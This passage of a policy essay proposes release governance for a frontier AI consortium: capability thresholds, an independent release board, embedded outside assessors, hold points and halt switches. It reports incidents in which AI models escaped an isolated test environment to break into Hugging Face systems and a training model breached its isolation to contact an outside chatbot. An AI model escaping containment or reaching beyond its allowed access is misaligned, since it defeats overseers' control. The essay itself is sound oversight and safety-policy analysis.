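Before the main training run, the partners should write down which abilities would rule out each kind of release and how they will test for them. Neither collider laboratory did this before its safety review.

The plan should specify how many times to run each test. If a model fails to break into a test network in 20 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row.

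Somebody also has to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold, and developers may not be the best judges. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that models from mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's report and other internal data, so they disagreed mainly about how to read the evidence.

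A release board separate from the builders should therefore apply the thresholds. It might have nine members with fixed terms, none recently employed by a partner. The partners would pay for the board in advance so that they could not cut its budget after an unwelcome ruling. They could block a release the board approved, but they could not overrule its refusal.

OpenAI gives its internal experts less power. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, and top management can approve or reject the recommendations. A board committee oversees the decisions.

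The French regulator that held up ITER is the best precedent for an outside body with a real veto. But no scientific consortium has given outsiders this much control over something it wanted to publish, and the partners might resent it. The board could also refuse a useful model because a threshold was set badly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus in the field, so some thresholds will probably look badly chosen within a year. The partners should be able to tighten a threshold at any time but loosen one only before they see the results, and they should publish their reasons for loosening it. If the model shows a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for, the board should treat that as a failed test until it has ruled on it.

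### An assessor who is free to publish

The board needs evidence that the builders did not produce, and outsiders need a way to check the board. An outside assessor can help with both. Until recently, AI companies closely controlled what such assessors published. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract terms that required assessors to submit their work for written approval before publishing it.

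Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what falls into them.

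春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that the team cannot normally see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how Anthropic's models are built. The article also describes three levels of access, at the lowest of which Anthropic must approve what an assessor publishes. Above that, assessors can publish without approval and say whether they thought any redactions were justified. METR is so far the only assessor at the top level.

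The right to redact can greatly limit the evidence an outside assessor publishes. On 5 November, METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

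A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report. Pip White, who runs Anthropic's business in Britain and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the material could help competitors. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial secrecy was a reason to withhold the report from the public but not from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026).

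On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms vary by organisation. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that is taking no payment, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI refused. It will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

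Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers, has a team of six at OpenAI for four months (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the arrangement's publication terms. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

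OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. Many safety researchers thought the pilot fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The table compares these arrangements with the proposed consortium.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Proposed consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
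| Who decides what assessors see | Anthropic, which grants employee-like access with a few exceptions | OpenAI | The release board |
| Who can redact a report | Anthropic, in categories that it interprets | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | The board, after hearing the builders |
| Who can delay a report | Anthropic has no veto over publication | OpenAI wants time to fix problems first | The board, for up to 30 days |
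| Who can release a model despite an assessor's objections | Anthropic | OpenAI | Only the board and the partners together |

A consortium should copy the assessors' right to describe what they could not see or publish, but move the power to redact from the builders to the board. Because a board might still want to hide evidence of its own mistakes, the partners should also let the parliaments that fund them read the full report in confidence. Anthropic had not done this for the British committee.

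Such an assessor would be expensive and could leak secrets. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are rivals, but they all accepted some risk of leaks when they gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Partners who have agreed to build a model together should find it easier to share an assessor than these competitors did.

### Hold points and the power to stop

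Testing a finished model is too late to catch some dangers. In July 2026, during a security test, OpenAI's models escaped from an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face. The main model involved was a research model OpenAI did not plan to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing final versions could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

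In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI has since divided a model's life into three stages: research, use by its own staff and release to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During training OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet trust the model's own behaviour.

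OpenAI also wants checks during training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It calls full safety cases an aspiration because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

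OpenAI's halt system, which it calls the Control Room, stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher has not written a stop function. There is a delay because those computers store their permission to run the model for a short time before checking it again. The models also stop if the Control Room fails.

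A fast shutdown switch helps only if somebody decides to use it in time. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. But it took two and a half hours to stop the job, so a fast switch would have made little difference unless somebody had decided sooner to use it.

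In a consortium this decision would be even slower if staff had to call the partners first, so the custodian should be able to stop a model immediately. Each partner and the assessor should have the same right for up to 14 days if they give written reasons. If the board does not allow the work to resume within that time, the model should stay off, so that, as at ITER, the people who want to continue have to make the case.

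The consortium should set hold points before the main training run, at fixed stages during it, before staff use the model, before outsiders use it and before anyone publishes its weights. At each one, the custodian's permission to run the model would expire unless the board renewed it. This design is an inference, although OpenAI's system shows that a developer can build the technical part.

Giving every partner a right to stop work creates the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because one partner's false alarm can halt everyone. If each of seven partners has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 30% chance that at least one will interrupt work on a safe model. At that rate, a permanent veto would be intolerable, but a 14-day pause would delay work by only about four days on average. If the partners were using as many chips as Europe's new laboratory expects to have, and had no other use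 for them during the pause, two idle weeks would cost roughly €8–11 million.

### Dissent, appeal and later review

When physicists in OPERA and CDF took their names off papers, readers did not automatically learn why. Board members and partners should give written reasons for their votes, and the consortium should publish the minority's reasons on the same day as the decision. If publishing a reason would help an attacker, the board should publish a summary, and the assessor should confirm that the summary is fair. However, members who expect to be named publicly may speak less freely in the meeting or say what an audience at home wants to hear.

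Employees also need a way to object. OpenAI lets any employee propose an incident for public disclosure, and its Safety Advisory Group resolves any disagreement. A consortium should let employees take objections directly to the outside assessor.

An outvoted partner should also be able to appeal to someone other than the people who outvoted it, which ALICE's rules do not allow. A panel of three could check within two weeks whether the board had followed its rules and considered all the evidence. It could send a decision back but not make a new one. An appeal against a release would suspend it, while an appeal against a refusal would leave the model unreleased. Partners could use appeals to stall, so each should get only one per decision unless new evidence appears. Transluce's agreement has a similar route, in which disagreements go to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee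 of OpenAI's board, which is still part of the organisation under review.

The NIH's graded access to genetic data is a good example to follow after release. The consortium should start with a few users on the custodian's computers, add more as evidence accumulates and withdraw access if something goes wrong. After six months, the assessor should compare predictions based on the tests with what users did and publish the result. The board could then see which tests to stop trusting, but this would require keeping staff on an old model when everyone wants to work on the next one.

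Publishing the weights needs a harder test. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, it retrained copies to be as dangerous as it could make them. Outside assessors reviewed the method, and OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. A consortium should do the same, and also let outside assessors do some of the retraining.

### Seven partners and a late result

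Suppose the seven partners from the voting example have finished a model and plan to release it in three weeks. They had agreed to withhold the weights if the model could break into a well-defended network without human help. The builders ran 40 trials on test networks, and the model failed every time.

The assessor then repeats the test with better supporting software, and the model succeeds in six of 40 trials. This could easily happen. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, pointed out in October that such software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. The assessor orders a pause, and the custodian cuts off access for everyone except the testers. All seven partners receive the same evidence on the same day, so none can prepare its position before the others know.

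The builders object that the assessor's software is unrealistic. The board asks a second team to try different networks and different software, without seeing the assessor's results. Ten days later, that team reports five successes in 40. The board rules that the model has crossed the threshold and that the partners may not publish the weights.

The two universities disagree, arguing that hospitals and small companies need a model they can run themselves to find their own weaknesses, and that someone else will publish a similar one within a year. These are serious arguments, and the consortium publishes them with the decision. The universities appeal, but the panel finds no fault in the procedure. The universities cannot release the model on their own because they hold only two of the five shares needed to unlock it.

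The board does allow a narrower release to vetted security teams, who would use the model on the custodian's computers. OpenAI limits access to some of its strongest cyber-defence tools in a similar way through its Daybreak programme. Five partners, who together pay 90% of the cost, vote in favour and the universities vote against, so the proposal would pass under any of the three voting rules.

The company has promised its customers a product based on the model, and it threatened to leave unless the board approved a general release. If the partners gave in, they could face the same threat at every later threshold. Under the agreement they signed before training, a partner that leaves keeps its own code but loses its deposit and its access to the model. The remaining partners encrypt the weights with a new key, so the company's share of the old key no longer works.

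If the company leaves, six partners remain, and a two-thirds majority falls from five votes to four. Releasing a model they have already trained should still require five votes, so that the departure doesn't make release easier. The remaining partners would lose 15% of their income and some good engineers. Those engineers would know how to train the model, so the company might build a similar one elsewhere, which the agreement would not cover.

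The whole process takes about six weeks, including the appeal. OpenAI faced a comparable decision in August, when preliminary evidence suggested that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyber ability, the highest in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced the finding. The company had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest model for two weeks and put off its largest planned run, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported. OpenAI could act quickly because it did not have to persuade six partners, but for the same reason it could have carried on without anyone else's agreement.

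### Would the board be captured, too slow or ignored?

Critics already say that outside assessors are too close to the companies. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it shares a building with some of those companies' employees. Gyges also calls METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. Critics have similar doubts about OpenAI's assessors. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

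METR's conduct is some evidence against capture. In its October review of another part of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much harm, rather than because the safeguards worked. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk. Anthropic could have vetoed that review and did not, but this does not guarantee that it would allow the next one. Gyges is therefore right that an assessor should not depend on permission that the company can withdraw.

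A consortium can fix that part of the problem by contract. The partners could appoint the assessor for five years, pay it from money set aside at the start, and bar its staff from working for a partner for two years afterwards. They should also hire a second assessor for the most important tests. These measures would not remove friendships or the shared assumptions of a small field. The reviewers of the LHC's safety had both. A drill with a planted fault, like LIGO's fake signal, would be a better check.

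Slowness is a fair complaint, and the partners could lose their lead in six weeks. But OpenAI, which has stronger competitors than any joint project does, paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, after the model reached the outside chatbot. The board could also approve a trial with a few hundred users within a week, even if it took six months to decide whether to release the weights. Whenever it extends a review, it should have to publish an estimate of how much the delay will harm people who could be using the model.

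The third worry is that a partner will ignore the board, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India. Under the proposed design, a partner would also have to get past the custodian, which is much harder than bypassing the board. The custodian's staff could still give in to a determined host government, and a contract can't be relied on to stop one.

Companies can also refuse outside tests they have not committed to accept. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute. In December, a British minister said the country's AI Security Institute still had strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and was still testing the most capable models before their release (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Such a relationship may produce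 good tests for years, but the developer can always decline the next one. Governments that fund a joint model should make outside testing a condition of the first grant, because they will have much less influence once the model is finished.
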